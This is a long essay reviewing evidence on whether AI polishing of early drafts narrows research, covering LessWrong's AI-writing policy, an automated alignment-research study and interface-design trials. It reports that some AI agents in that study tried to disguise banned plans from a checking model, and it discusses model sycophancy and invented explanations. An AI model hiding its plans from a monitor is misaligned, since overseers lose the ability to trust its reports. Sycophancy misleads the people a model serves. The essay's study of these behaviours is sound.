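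The main reason for the new policy is that readers treat a post as testimony. They want to know what the author believes, and they may ask why she is so confident about a claim. If the confidence came from a model's edit, she may have to admit that she doesn't share it. The moderators add that such edits often change the meaning, and that authors miss the changes because it is hard to stay attentive when reading AI prose. Belem and colleagues found that paraphrases often make tentative claims sound more certain, which supports the claim that edits often change the meaning.

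One moderator partly disagreed, and cared less about false statements of belief than about an implicit promise that every sentence is worth reading. The moderator wanted AI text to look like a quotation so that people skimming a post would not mistake it for the author's words.

These reasons are about what readers can trust, so the policy is not designed to keep authors exploring. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the site, said in the discussion that light editing means changing a few individual sentences, while heavy editing means rewriting several in a row or adding paragraphs. He was happy for models to suggest moving a section. The table compares these rules with the risks of early polishing.

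| What the model does | Label required? | Could it settle a question the author had left open? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects a few sentences | no | rarely |
| Rewrites several sentences in a row | yes | sometimes |
| Suggests a new order for the sections | no | yes, by changing which idea leads |
| Supplies an argument that the author puts into her own words | no | yes |
| Adds a paragraph | yes | yes |

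If the alignment researcher asked a model whether her note is about deception or sycophancy, accepted the answer, and wrote every word of the post herself, she would not need to label the post, even though the most important choice would have come from the model. She would have to label the whole post if she instead explored the problem for a month and then had a model write up her conclusions.

Other sites can reasonably choose differently. The EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement, requires authors to disclose AI use and makes low-quality posts less visible, but otherwise leaves readers to decide what to read.

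### Authors who rely on a model

Neel Nanda, who studies what happens inside AI models, objected that the new policy treated very different kinds of AI help the same. He often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of his past writing, and edits what comes back. By his reading, the rule would have required several of his popular posts on alignment to carry a label that readers take as a sign of poor quality. The moderators replied that they had not been thinking of dictation and that his posts were fine.

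Critics also complained that the line between light and heavy editing is vague. One argued that careful authors will avoid AI to be safe while careless ones will ignore the rule, and suggested a filter for people who want to read only AI-free posts. A moderator answered that the new policy is more permissive than the old one in almost every way.

One possible compromise is for the author to work through the idea aloud and then have a model clean up the transcript. Another author on LessWrong used Claude this way for a long series and, two-thirds of the way through, had not noticed any unintended additions or omissions. But the author later reported finding the transcripts "basically useless" and replacing almost every sentence by hand.

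The author mostly blamed the dictation for not explaining the ideas in enough detail for other people. The cleaned-up text had seemed good enough because the author already understood the points. A raw transcript, with its false starts, might have made the gaps more obvious, but it might also have been too tedious to reread. The cleaned-up version was still useful as a skeleton for the rewrite.

*In Defense of Writing With an LLM* (Stafiniak, 2026), a reply to Mills written with Claude, is the most detailed defence of AI writing. Stafiniak blogs about philosophy of mind alongside a full-time job, and says his ideas would have stayed in fragments without Claude. For people like him, the choice is often between an AI-written article and none. He also thinks prose was never a reliable guide to thought, since academic philosophy contains both muddled thinking in elegant prose and original ideas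 in almost unreadable prose.

Stafiniak argues that thinking and writing sentences are separate activities, and that people combined them only because they had no alternative. His own case is better evidence for this than for polishing early drafts, because he had read and argued about these subjects for years before he asked Claude for an article. The alignment researcher has only half a page about something she saw this morning.

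He also describes how finished text could help people explore. Claude writes a broad survey of a subject, and he looks for what is missing, sometimes adding only a phrase. Claude then writes a new survey that includes it, and they repeat this. The method could work well for someone who can tell that something is missing, but less well for a newcomer, who may accept the survey as complete.

Stafiniak concedes several points to the other side. He says Mills missed the worst problem, which is that a model can build a coherent picture, with arguments and citations, that has drifted towards what the user wants to be true. He keeps some of Claude's arguments because they are interesting, even if he would not have made them himself. He also accepts that readers lose information about how firmly the author holds each claim, and that disclosing AI use doesn't restore it.

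His article happens to include an example of the problem. According to the postscript, a friend raised a challenge after reading a draft, but Stafiniak adds in brackets that Claude jumped to conclusions, since the friend had not seen the article. He caught the mistake because he knew what his friend had read. The alignment researcher has no similar knowledge that would let her catch an invented explanation of why her model gave in.

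Some people say they can't put their thoughts into words without a model. On LessWrong, one user asked what the 2025 policy meant for somebody who did 40% to 50% of their thinking with Claude. The user pointed out that a comment written with Claude's help had received 13 upvotes, while another in the same discussion written without it had received one. Two comments prove very little, and upvotes measure readers' reactions rather than how widely the author explored. But a rule that silences people who need a model to express themselves would also narrow the pool of ideas.

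The moderators later recommended that authors who struggle with English write in their first language and ask a model for a word-for-word translation. That leaves the argument as the author wrote it, but it doesn't help people who struggle to express themselves in any language.

Another user asked a model how an alignment researcher who works with current AI systems would react to a draft, and reported that the post "is now much better and remains unpublished". That is a good result only if the user was right to hold it back. Either way, the criticism led the user to revise the draft, whereas polishing might have led them to publish it.

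### Models in conceptual work

Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical and philosophical side of alignment, complained in 2024 that models were much more useful to him for programming than for research. This puzzled him because both tasks involve turning an informal description into a formal one. When a model wrote bad code, he could keep pointing out the faults until the program worked. But in discussions of alignment, Claude agreed enthusiastically and summarised his points back to him, and its attempts at structured reasoning were usually wrong.

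Demski thought part of the trouble was that developers train models to answer requests immediately. His brother once told Microsoft's Bing chatbot that he was thinking about making a role-playing game. Before he had finished explaining his specific idea, Bing produced a list of generic advice. Asking what kind of game he meant would have been better. An assistant makes the same mistake if it polishes the alignment researcher's note without asking what she means by "goes along".

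He proposed pairing alignment researchers with engineers who would build tools around the researchers' work. In one design, a researcher would highlight a faulty passage and choose or write a correction. The system would then suggest a lasting change to its instructions and show examples of the effects, so the researcher could revise the change before accepting it. He wanted the researchers to have their own approach to alignment, because if the field's only plan were to use AI to work faster, there would be no definite research for AI to speed up.

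Demski wrote mostly about models older than Claude 3, and he found Claude 3 somewhat better. Commenters suggested that his long, rambling conversations partly caused the problems he described. His complaint about formal reasoning is badly out of date, given the proofs that AI produced in autumn 2026. His complaint about agreement has held up better. Two years later, Stafiniak, who is much happier with the results, describes models that improve a thesis in gratifying directions instead of correct ones.

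The researcher Sahil has proposed a more radical use of AI, which he calls "live theory". Theories normally spread because somebody fixes a definition and other people apply it to their own cases. That requires the author to decide early what the definition leaves out. Sahil suggests that AI could make formal definitions so easy to produce that nobody would need to settle on one for every purpose. People could share the informal idea, and AI would help make it precise wherever someone needed a formal version.

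Under this approach, the alignment researcher might share her rough note along with a few conversations that prompted it. A colleague testing chatbots could have AI turn "goes along" into a measure of how often a model drops a correct answer. Someone testing coding agents could have AI turn it into a measure of how often a model writes code it has just called unsafe. Each would have a precise version, and others could still interpret the note in new ways.

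This reverses the usual practice, because people keep the rough idea rather than the polished version. It could also make results hard to compare, since two teams might report opposite findings about "going along" after measuring different things. And if everyone used the same model to make the idea precise, the supposedly local definitions might end up similar. Live theory is a proposal about how research could work, so it is not evidence that models can preserve what matters in a vague idea.

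### AI researchers on ten measurable problems

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an Anthropic study in which AI agents did alignment research. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and obeying hidden instructions. For each failure, one group of agents surveyed the literature. Five others then spent up to 48 hours proposing and testing training methods, with about 30 minutes of training per method.

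Each method's score depended on three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests with fixed scoring. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. For example, if a perfect score was 1 and training raised a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7, the method achieved half of the possible improvement. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. An evaluator disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

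The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods. Each person had up to eight hours, and together they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts per failure, while the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

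Another test is more relevant to early drafts. The researchers started 30 new runs from the human ideas, one idea per run, and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully and try to improve it, but could abandon it after a fair try. The two sets of runs reached similar scores. Giving five agents different human ideas to start from did not help either.

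Human ideas may still have helped, because both sets of agents read the same survey of human research. When the researchers removed the survey in one run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. That comparison rests on one run of each kind, so it is only suggestive.

Fast feedback may also explain why the starting point mattered little. An agent with a poor idea could find out within an hour and try something else. If that is the explanation, starting from a polished draft should also do little harm on problems like these. The study compared runs with and without human ideas, so it did not test the effect of polishing those ideas. A simple follow-up would start half of the runs from researchers' first notes and half from AI-polished versions of them.

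The agents did well without exploring widely. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following the dominant approach in the literature. On power seeking, 95% used one family of methods, which trains a model to prefer some answers over others. Across the ten failures, how broadly the agents explored was unrelated to how well they did. On two failures, though, they switched to a different type of training once it gave better results.

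Forcing the agents to be more original had mixed effects. In two extra runs, a model rejected any method it did not consider novel enough. The winning methods scored at least as well as before on the benchmarks. In a separate test using open-ended conversations, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. So the ordinary runs may have missed at least one good approach.

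The agents also had to write up every method as a short paper before testing it. The paper recorded what the agent had planned and the benchmarks tested whether it worked, so polishing an untested idea was sensible in this setting, although critics of early polishing warn against it. Another model compared each paper with the code and rejected any that did not match. Even so, 8 of the 1,601 methods came from agents that had tried to disguise a banned plan in their description.

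Most of this protection is missing when the problem is ill-defined. The study's list defines deception as stating, under pressure, something the model privately knows to be false, and sycophancy as giving in to a user's stated belief. The alignment researcher doesn't know which of these she has seen, or whether "privately knows" means anything for her model. Somebody had to answer such questions before the agents could start. Chen and colleagues say their results may not apply to open-ended research, and agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new to have a benchmark.

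Choosing a single measure too early was harmful even on these problems, because agents that optimised only one benchmark produced methods that did not generalise. An ill-defined problem may not have any benchmark yet, so a researcher who settles on one definition would not see this kind of failure.

### Choosing between proposals

Baig and colleagues tested whether models can judge research that has no agreed measure of success by asking them to choose between AI safety proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals individually, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher out of five.

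The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. With 92 pairs, guessing would score between roughly 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, so even the best result is only weak evidence of skill. Most models scored near chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

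People found the task hard too. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion and requiring strong confidence raised agreement to 68%, and keeping only pairs with clear differences in score raised it further. The 77% therefore applies to pairs chosen because people tended to agree about them. A commenter on *TASTE* also doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

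The low initial agreement may matter for polishing. One model wrote all the proposals, so they probably read about equally well, but experienced researchers still disagreed about which were better. Some disagreed about whether a technique would work, while others had misread the text. The study didn't include rough proposals, so it can't show whether researchers would have agreed more about those.

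Baig and colleagues also found some evidence that models focus too much on how well a proposal answers its question. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those are part of the 92, it must have agreed with them on only about 4 of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. With so few pairs, this is tentative, but it would be a serious fault in an adviser on early drafts. If the alignment researcher realises that "is it lying?" is the wrong question, such a model might give her draft a lower score for not answering it.

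### Testing polishing on alignment researchers

No study appears to measure whether polishing narrows alignment research. The evidence about AI researchers and research judgement shows where models are strong or weak, but none of it compares what people do after receiving rough versus polished versions of their own notes.

Sixty alignment researchers could take part in the experiment outlined at the start, which compares polished notes with rough ones. Each would write a half-page note on each of two problems that have no benchmark, such as what would count as a model hiding its aims, and an AI assistant would restructure one of the notes and fill its gaps. A week later, each researcher would spend four hours on each problem, in random order, and record every framing they seriously considered. They would finish with a one-page proposal for each problem. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues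 paid, ten hours from each of the sixty researchers would cost $90,000 in total.

People who did not know which notes had been polished would sort the framings into families. The study could then measure the spread of framings with Shannon entropy, which Chen and colleagues used for their agents' methods. Entropy is higher when the framings are spread more evenly over more families. A family containing a fraction p of the framings contributes −p log₂ p, and the entropy is the sum over all families. Eight equally common families give 3 bits. If polishing moved half of the framings into one family and left the rest spread evenly over the other seven, the entropy would fall to 2.4 bits, about the same as for five equally common families.

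Having fewer framings would not be a loss if polishing had removed only bad ones. To check this, other researchers would score the final proposals, discuss their disagreements and score them again, as in *TASTE*. The scores would still be noisy. With 60 pairs of proposals, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting an average quality difference of 0.36 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a smaller one. The judges could also fail to recognise a rare, excellent idea, so the researchers should check after two years which framings people are still using.

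## Trials of tools meant to keep early work open

Long before language models, interface researchers suspected that polishing early narrows design work, and they built tools to delay polishing. Most trials of these tools compare an entire new program with an ordinary one, so they can show that a way of working helps, but rarely which part of it helps.

### Sketch software that left drawings rough

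In the 1990s, designers of computer interfaces could sketch on paper or use software that required exact details. *Interactive Sketching for the Early Stages of User Interface Design* (Landay and Myers, 1995) describes a designer who knows she wants a palette of tools but not which tools. The software still required her to choose the palette's size, colour, position and icons. Landay and Myers's program, SILK, let her sketch the palette with an electronic pen and did not tidy the drawing.

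SILK recognised four kinds of stroke: rectangles, ellipses, straight lines and squiggles that stood for text. It then checked their arrangement against a set of rules. A small rectangle inside a tall, narrow one was probably a scroll bar, so the designer could drag it up and down even though it still looked hand-drawn. If no rule fitted, SILK left the strokes as they were until she drew more. She could also ask for another guess or draw in a mode with no guessing. SILK replaced the sketch with standard buttons and menus only when she asked, and she still had to settle details such as colour and alignment.

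SILK therefore separated working out what a draft means from making it look finished, two jobs that an AI assistant usually does together. *Demonstrating the Electronic Cocktail Napkin* (Gross and Do, 1996) describes a pen-based tool for early design that gave users more control over meaning by letting them program which drawings it recognised and how it interpreted them. An architect, for example, could decide what her own symbols stood for instead of adopting the software's.

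Landay and Myers wanted to keep the rough look partly because a polished one changes how colleagues respond to a draft. They cite a designer whose team discussed minor details when a draft looked finished, and a user study by Black, which found that a finished appearance "shifts attention from fundamental structural issues". They also timed one simple design, which took 53 seconds on paper, 70 in SILK and 329 in a conventional interface builder. AI has largely removed sketching's speed advantage, but the argument about attention still applies.

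*Sketching Interfaces* (Landay and Myers, 2001) reports a test of SILK with six designers, who each spent about an hour and a half designing a weather service for travellers. Each then discussed the result with a graduate student playing an engineer. The designers produced two designs each on average and rated SILK 6.2 out of 10. SILK identified the intended button, menu or other element only 69% of the time, which frustrated some designers. Half liked the roughness, and a few still preferred pencil and paper.

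Landay and Myers conclude that SILK supports creativity and that the designers did not fixate on one idea. But the instructions had asked for several alternatives, and nobody did the task with another tool, so we can't tell whether two designs each is more or fewer than usual. The observations about testing are more useful. When designers ran their sketches, they often noticed missing screens or steps and added them, which suggests that a rough draft can be complete enough to reveal a flaw.

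*Are informal tools better?* compared DEMAIS, a similar sketching program for multimedia, with pencil and paper and with Authorware, a conventional multimedia program. DEMAIS was better than Authorware for exploring and communicating how a design should behave. It was also better than paper for communicating, which suggests that its main advantage over paper was in showing ideas to other people.

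### Separate modes for widening and refining

Some recent tools show users several ideas before producing a finished version of any. Wen, Phung and colleagues (2025) built one for making images, called HAICo, which they describe in *Exploration vs. Fixation*. Someone who wants a poster about spending less time on phones first sees a grid of ideas drawn from distant subjects such as mythology, historical events and internet jokes. Each idea has a title, a short description and a thumbnail. The user can edit these ideas, ask for more or add their own, and then turn one into a full image.

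A second mode is for refining that image. The user types a change, and HAICo breaks it down into settings with several options each. In one example, a user with a picture of a cow interrupting students asked for the students to do something more fun. The options included making the cow a mascot, a playful coach or a tour guide. The user can return to the grid at any time without losing anything.

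Wen and colleagues had 24 people with no formal training in art or design make posters with HAICo and with ChatGPT, on a different theme each time. Both tools used the same text model and the same image models.

| Average per person | HAICo | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the finished posters, out of 5 | 3.22 | 2.41 |
| Difference between one person's posters (higher means more varied) | 0.48 | 0.36 |
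| Ideas turned into images | 2.88 | 2.04 |
| Requests for changes, per idea | 1.56 | 2.94 |

All four differences were statistically significant, but the posters did not differ significantly in usefulness or number. People also rated HAICo higher for supporting creativity and ease of use. With HAICo, they seem to have moved some effort from refining to exploring. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate of 4.5 requests for changes per person with HAICo and 6 with ChatGPT.

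This is the strongest trial of the current tools because it measured final work. Five people rated the posters without knowing which tool produced them, and the reported statistic implies that no participant's posters were rated more novel with ChatGPT than with HAICo. But four of the five raters had taken part in the study, so they may have recognised the far-fetched comparisons that HAICo encourages.

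The separation into modes may not explain HAICo's advantage. Wen and colleagues also gave GPT-5 the participants' opening requests, either with an instruction to draw connections from distant subjects or with a plain request for creative and diverse ideas. The first instruction produced significantly more varied ideas. Anyone who types a similar instruction into an ordinary chatbot may therefore get part of HAICo's advantage.

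HAICo also supplied the ideas, so the trial did not test whether delaying a finished version helps people develop their own. The figure for variety measures only how much the same person's posters differed from each other. Different people's posters could have become more alike, since everyone's ideas came from one model. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not measure it.

### Several AI colleagues

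Another approach is to have several AI characters discuss the user's problem. *Towards AI as Colleagues* (Quan, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) tested MultiColleagues, a system in which the user picks a team of characters, such as a user researcher, a system architect and a market analyst. The characters speak in turn, and the user can join in, let them continue or call a facilitator for a summary. One button makes the characters explore widely, and another makes them focus on what is feasible.

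Twenty people brainstormed about a problem of their own with MultiColleagues and with ChatGPT, both running on GPT-4o. They rated the quality and novelty of their results at 5.95 out of 7 with MultiColleagues and 4.97 with ChatGPT. But when GPT-5 scored the conversations for originality, the averages were 3.78 and 3.59 out of 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither measure is a good test of the final ideas, because the ratings are the users' own impressions and the GPT-5 scores cover whole conversations, in which AI produced most of the text.

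People's own contributions also branched more with MultiColleagues, with 6.5 subtopics per main topic compared with 3.5. But they also typed about twice as many words, so there was more text in which to find subtopics. Quan and colleagues say people participated more because the characters offered one or two points at a time, while ChatGPT's first answer was often so complete that people had little to add. A polished draft that looks complete may likewise leave its author feeling there is nothing to add.

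### A simulated focus group

*Focus Gen* (Choi, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated people to show designers what different audiences might want. The system has 1,000 of them, each with an invented life story and a demographic profile based on census data. The designer picks some and asks about their preferences. Each one then produces an image and revises it up to five times to fit its preferences. The results may contradict the designer's first idea, although the simulated people don't criticise it directly.

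Choi and colleagues measured the variety of the images with software and by asking 20 people to compare sets of nine. In both tests, images from simulated people were more varied than images revised by a generic AI assistant. The software's average difference score was 0.19 for the simulated people and 0.12 for the assistant. No designers took part, so the comparison measured only the system's output, not how people use it.

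The life stories may matter less than they appear to. The prompts for the simulated people were much longer and more varied than those for the generic assistant, and Choi and colleagues say this difference alone could explain some of the gain. Murthy and colleagues had already found that unrelated, shuffled text increased variety more than characters did.

Real people were still more varied. Images based on their answers to an open question about their preferences scored 0.26, compared with 0.19 for the simulated people. In another test, 27 people supplied their own profiles and then ranked images. Their rankings correlated only weakly with those of their simulated versions (0.26, not statistically significant). Designers could therefore be misled if they treat the simulation as audience research.

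Sixteen creative professionals also tried the system for a task they had just done with their usual AI tool. They agreed strongly that it suggested ideas they had not thought of. One participant, who was designing a coffee festival poster, was impressed by an image of a caffeine molecule. But everyone used the systems in the same order, and the underlying models differed, so Choi and colleagues say the two cannot be compared. They also warn about stereotypes. Two participants got robot mascots for a beauty fair only after adding simulated people from another demographic group, which may reflect the model's assumptions about that group rather than its members' tastes.

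### Keeping the writer typing

A chat window encourages people to describe the text they want instead of writing it. In *Beyond chat*, Ocampo, Bown and Grace added an editor where both the person and the AI could change the text. At a museum event in Sydney in 2023, 11 visitors wrote short science fiction stories with the chat window and the editor, while 12 used the chat window alone.

People with the editor were more likely to say that the story contained their own words and less likely to say that the AI had done most of the work, but these differences were not statistically significant. The researchers did not assess the stories. The written answers suggest that people with only the chat window tended to supply ideas and let the AI write, while those with the editor more often wrote something first and asked the AI to improve or expand it.

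The editor seems to have encouraged polishing. One person wrote a simple story, asked for "bigger words, more description", and then found that the style no longer felt like their own. That may still be better than having the AI write everything, because the person had worked out a story before the AI changed it.

Ocampo and colleagues later improved the editor so that the AI could change a few words without replacing the whole text. They tried it with 25 people but had no comparison group. Participants enjoyed it but had trouble telling which edits were the AI's, and they wanted a better record of earlier versions. LessWrong's marked AI blocks show readers which text is the AI's, but an author needs to see the AI's changes while she is still writing.

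### Questions and several readings

An assistant could also respond to a vague draft by asking what it means, or by offering several interpretations. *Designing for Productive Misinterpretation* (Hammond, 2026) proposes the second approach for sketches. If an engineer draws a diagonal line through a structure, most software would give it only one meaning. Hammond's imagined tool would show the line as a rigid support, a cable under tension and a force, all laid over the original drawing. The engineer could switch between them and undo any change.

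Hammond argues that a designer who misreads her own line as a cable may discover a new kind of structure, and that correcting the line automatically would remove this chance. The argument resembles Goldschmidt's account of Naomi's drawing, but Hammond has not yet tested such a tool.

HAICo's refining mode is the closest tested example. Its users changed at least one of the suggested options in about 75% of refinements, and seven of the 24 said the options led them in directions they would not have considered. This shows people will use alternative interpretations when they are one click away. But the options were different ways of carrying out a request, and none prompted users to consider whether the request made sense. An assistant that offered three ways to write "napping impairs memory" would leave the sleep researcher with the same thesis.

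The form of a question may matter too. Choi and colleagues asked 23 people one open question about their preferences for a design, and asked 17 others specific questions about features such as colour and lighting. The images based on the open answers were about 30% more varied. Open answers from simulated people also led to more varied images. If this applies to notes, asking "What made you write this?" would keep more possibilities open than asking "Is this about deception or sycophancy?"

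### One note and three assistants

An invented example shows how these approaches could differ. Suppose the alignment researcher's note has grown to three lines:

The model drops the right answer when the user objects. It seems to have the information to reject the objection but goes along anyway, though less so on technical questions. Is the problem that it gives in, or did its first answer never mean much?

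The first assistant polishes the note to say that language models show sycophancy by abandoning answers they know to be correct, that the effect is weaker in technical subjects, and that future work should train them to stand firm. The polished version reads well and could open a grant application, but it states as fact that the model knows the answer, which the writer had doubted in the last line of the note.

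The second assistant doesn't change the note and asks what she means by "know better" and "goes along". She can't answer from memory, so she rereads the conversations and finds two behaviours she had been treating as one. In some conversations, the model tells the user that he is right but keeps using its own answer in later calculations. In others, it switches to the user's answer completely.

The third assistant returns three readings that cannot all be true of the same conversation:

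- The model has a view and hides it to please the user. It should then return to its first answer when the user is no longer involved.
- The model has no settled view. It should then give different answers to the same question even when nobody objects.
- The model treats the objection as evidence. It should then give way more often to users who offer good reasons.

| Question | Polished version | Two questions | Three readings |
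|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model have a view of its own? | settled without evidence | open | open, with ways to test it |
| What does "goes along" mean? | settled as abandoning the answer | open until she checks | a different answer in each reading |
| Why is the effect weaker on technical questions? | reported as a fact to accept | still in the note, but nobody asked | open, and each reading could explain it |
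| Might there be two behaviours? | hidden | discovered | easy to miss |

Each alternative has a strength and a weakness. The questions sent her back to the evidence, but only about the phrases the assistant picked. The readings gave her tests she might not have thought of, but a list of three can look complete. She could spend weeks choosing among the three readings before noticing that the first fits some conversations and the second fits others.

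The example also assumes that both alternatives work well. A weak assistant might ask about an unimportant phrase or offer three readings that differ only in wording. Researchers could find out how often these methods help by adding two groups to the experiment proposed for alignment researchers, one that receives questions about its notes and one that receives several readings.

### Costs

Keeping work open takes time and effort. Sessions with MultiColleagues lasted an average of 12.9 minutes, against 9.8 for ChatGPT, and some people had to keep bringing the discussion back to the topic. One said it took "firm willpower to keep this conversation stable". In the illustration, the polished version takes seconds to produce, while answering the two questions could take an afternoon.

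Some of that effort may be worth keeping. In Adobe's *Why creative friction can lead to better outcomes* (2026), creative professionals say that struggling with an idea is part of what makes the work theirs. One graphic designer said of posters made with AI, "It looks good, but it doesn't feel like I spent the time". The article concludes that removing friction can lower quality, but it relies on interviews and does not measure quality. People can also feel proud of a poor idea that they spent a long time on.

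People may also skip the widening step. Five of HAICo's users said that they would still choose ChatGPT when they already knew what they wanted. That is reasonable if they do know, but they may be mistaken. The sleep researcher, too, would have said that her note was about naps. Of the people who used HAICo before ChatGPT, only a few asked ChatGPT for ideas before requesting an image. HAICo presents its grid of ideas at the start, so its results may not apply to a tool that hides the same grid behind a button. All these trials were also short, and someone who uses such a tool every day may learn to click past the alternatives.

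In other cases, a clean version is the quickest way to find a flaw. Wen and colleagues point out that people often recognise what is wrong with an image only once they see it. A participant in Quan and colleagues' study preferred ChatGPT's answer because its sample data made the plan easier to understand. The alignment researcher might likewise object as soon as she reads that models "know" the right answer.

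That benefit depends on her objecting, which she is more likely to do if she asks for the clean version as a test, keeps the original beside it, and looks for sentences she doesn't believe. If she asks for it because she wants to be finished, she will probably read it less suspiciously.

### Practices with and without experimental support

Four practices have some support from experiments with people, though none of the experiments tested them on rough research notes:

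- Asking for ideas from distant subjects before asking for a finished version. With HAICo, this went with more novel and more varied posters, but not more useful ones.
- Making several versions before getting feedback on any of them, which led to better advertisements in Dow and colleagues' experiment.
- Labelling a polished draft as early and asking for feedback, which made Atlassian's reviewers as willing to criticise it as a rough one.
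- Asking open questions instead of specific ones when collecting preferences, which led to more varied images.

Other practices rest on argument, or on results too uncertain to count as support:

- Having an assistant ask what a phrase means before it edits the phrase.
- Having it return several incompatible readings, each with a way to test it.
- Writing in a shared editor instead of a chat window. Ocampo and colleagues' comparison points in this direction, but the differences could be due to chance.
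- Keeping a draft rough in appearance while its author is still thinking. Many designers recommend this, but Atilola and Linsey found no significant difference in fixation between sketches and more finished images.
- Keeping the original note and rereading it after seeing the clean version. This costs almost nothing.
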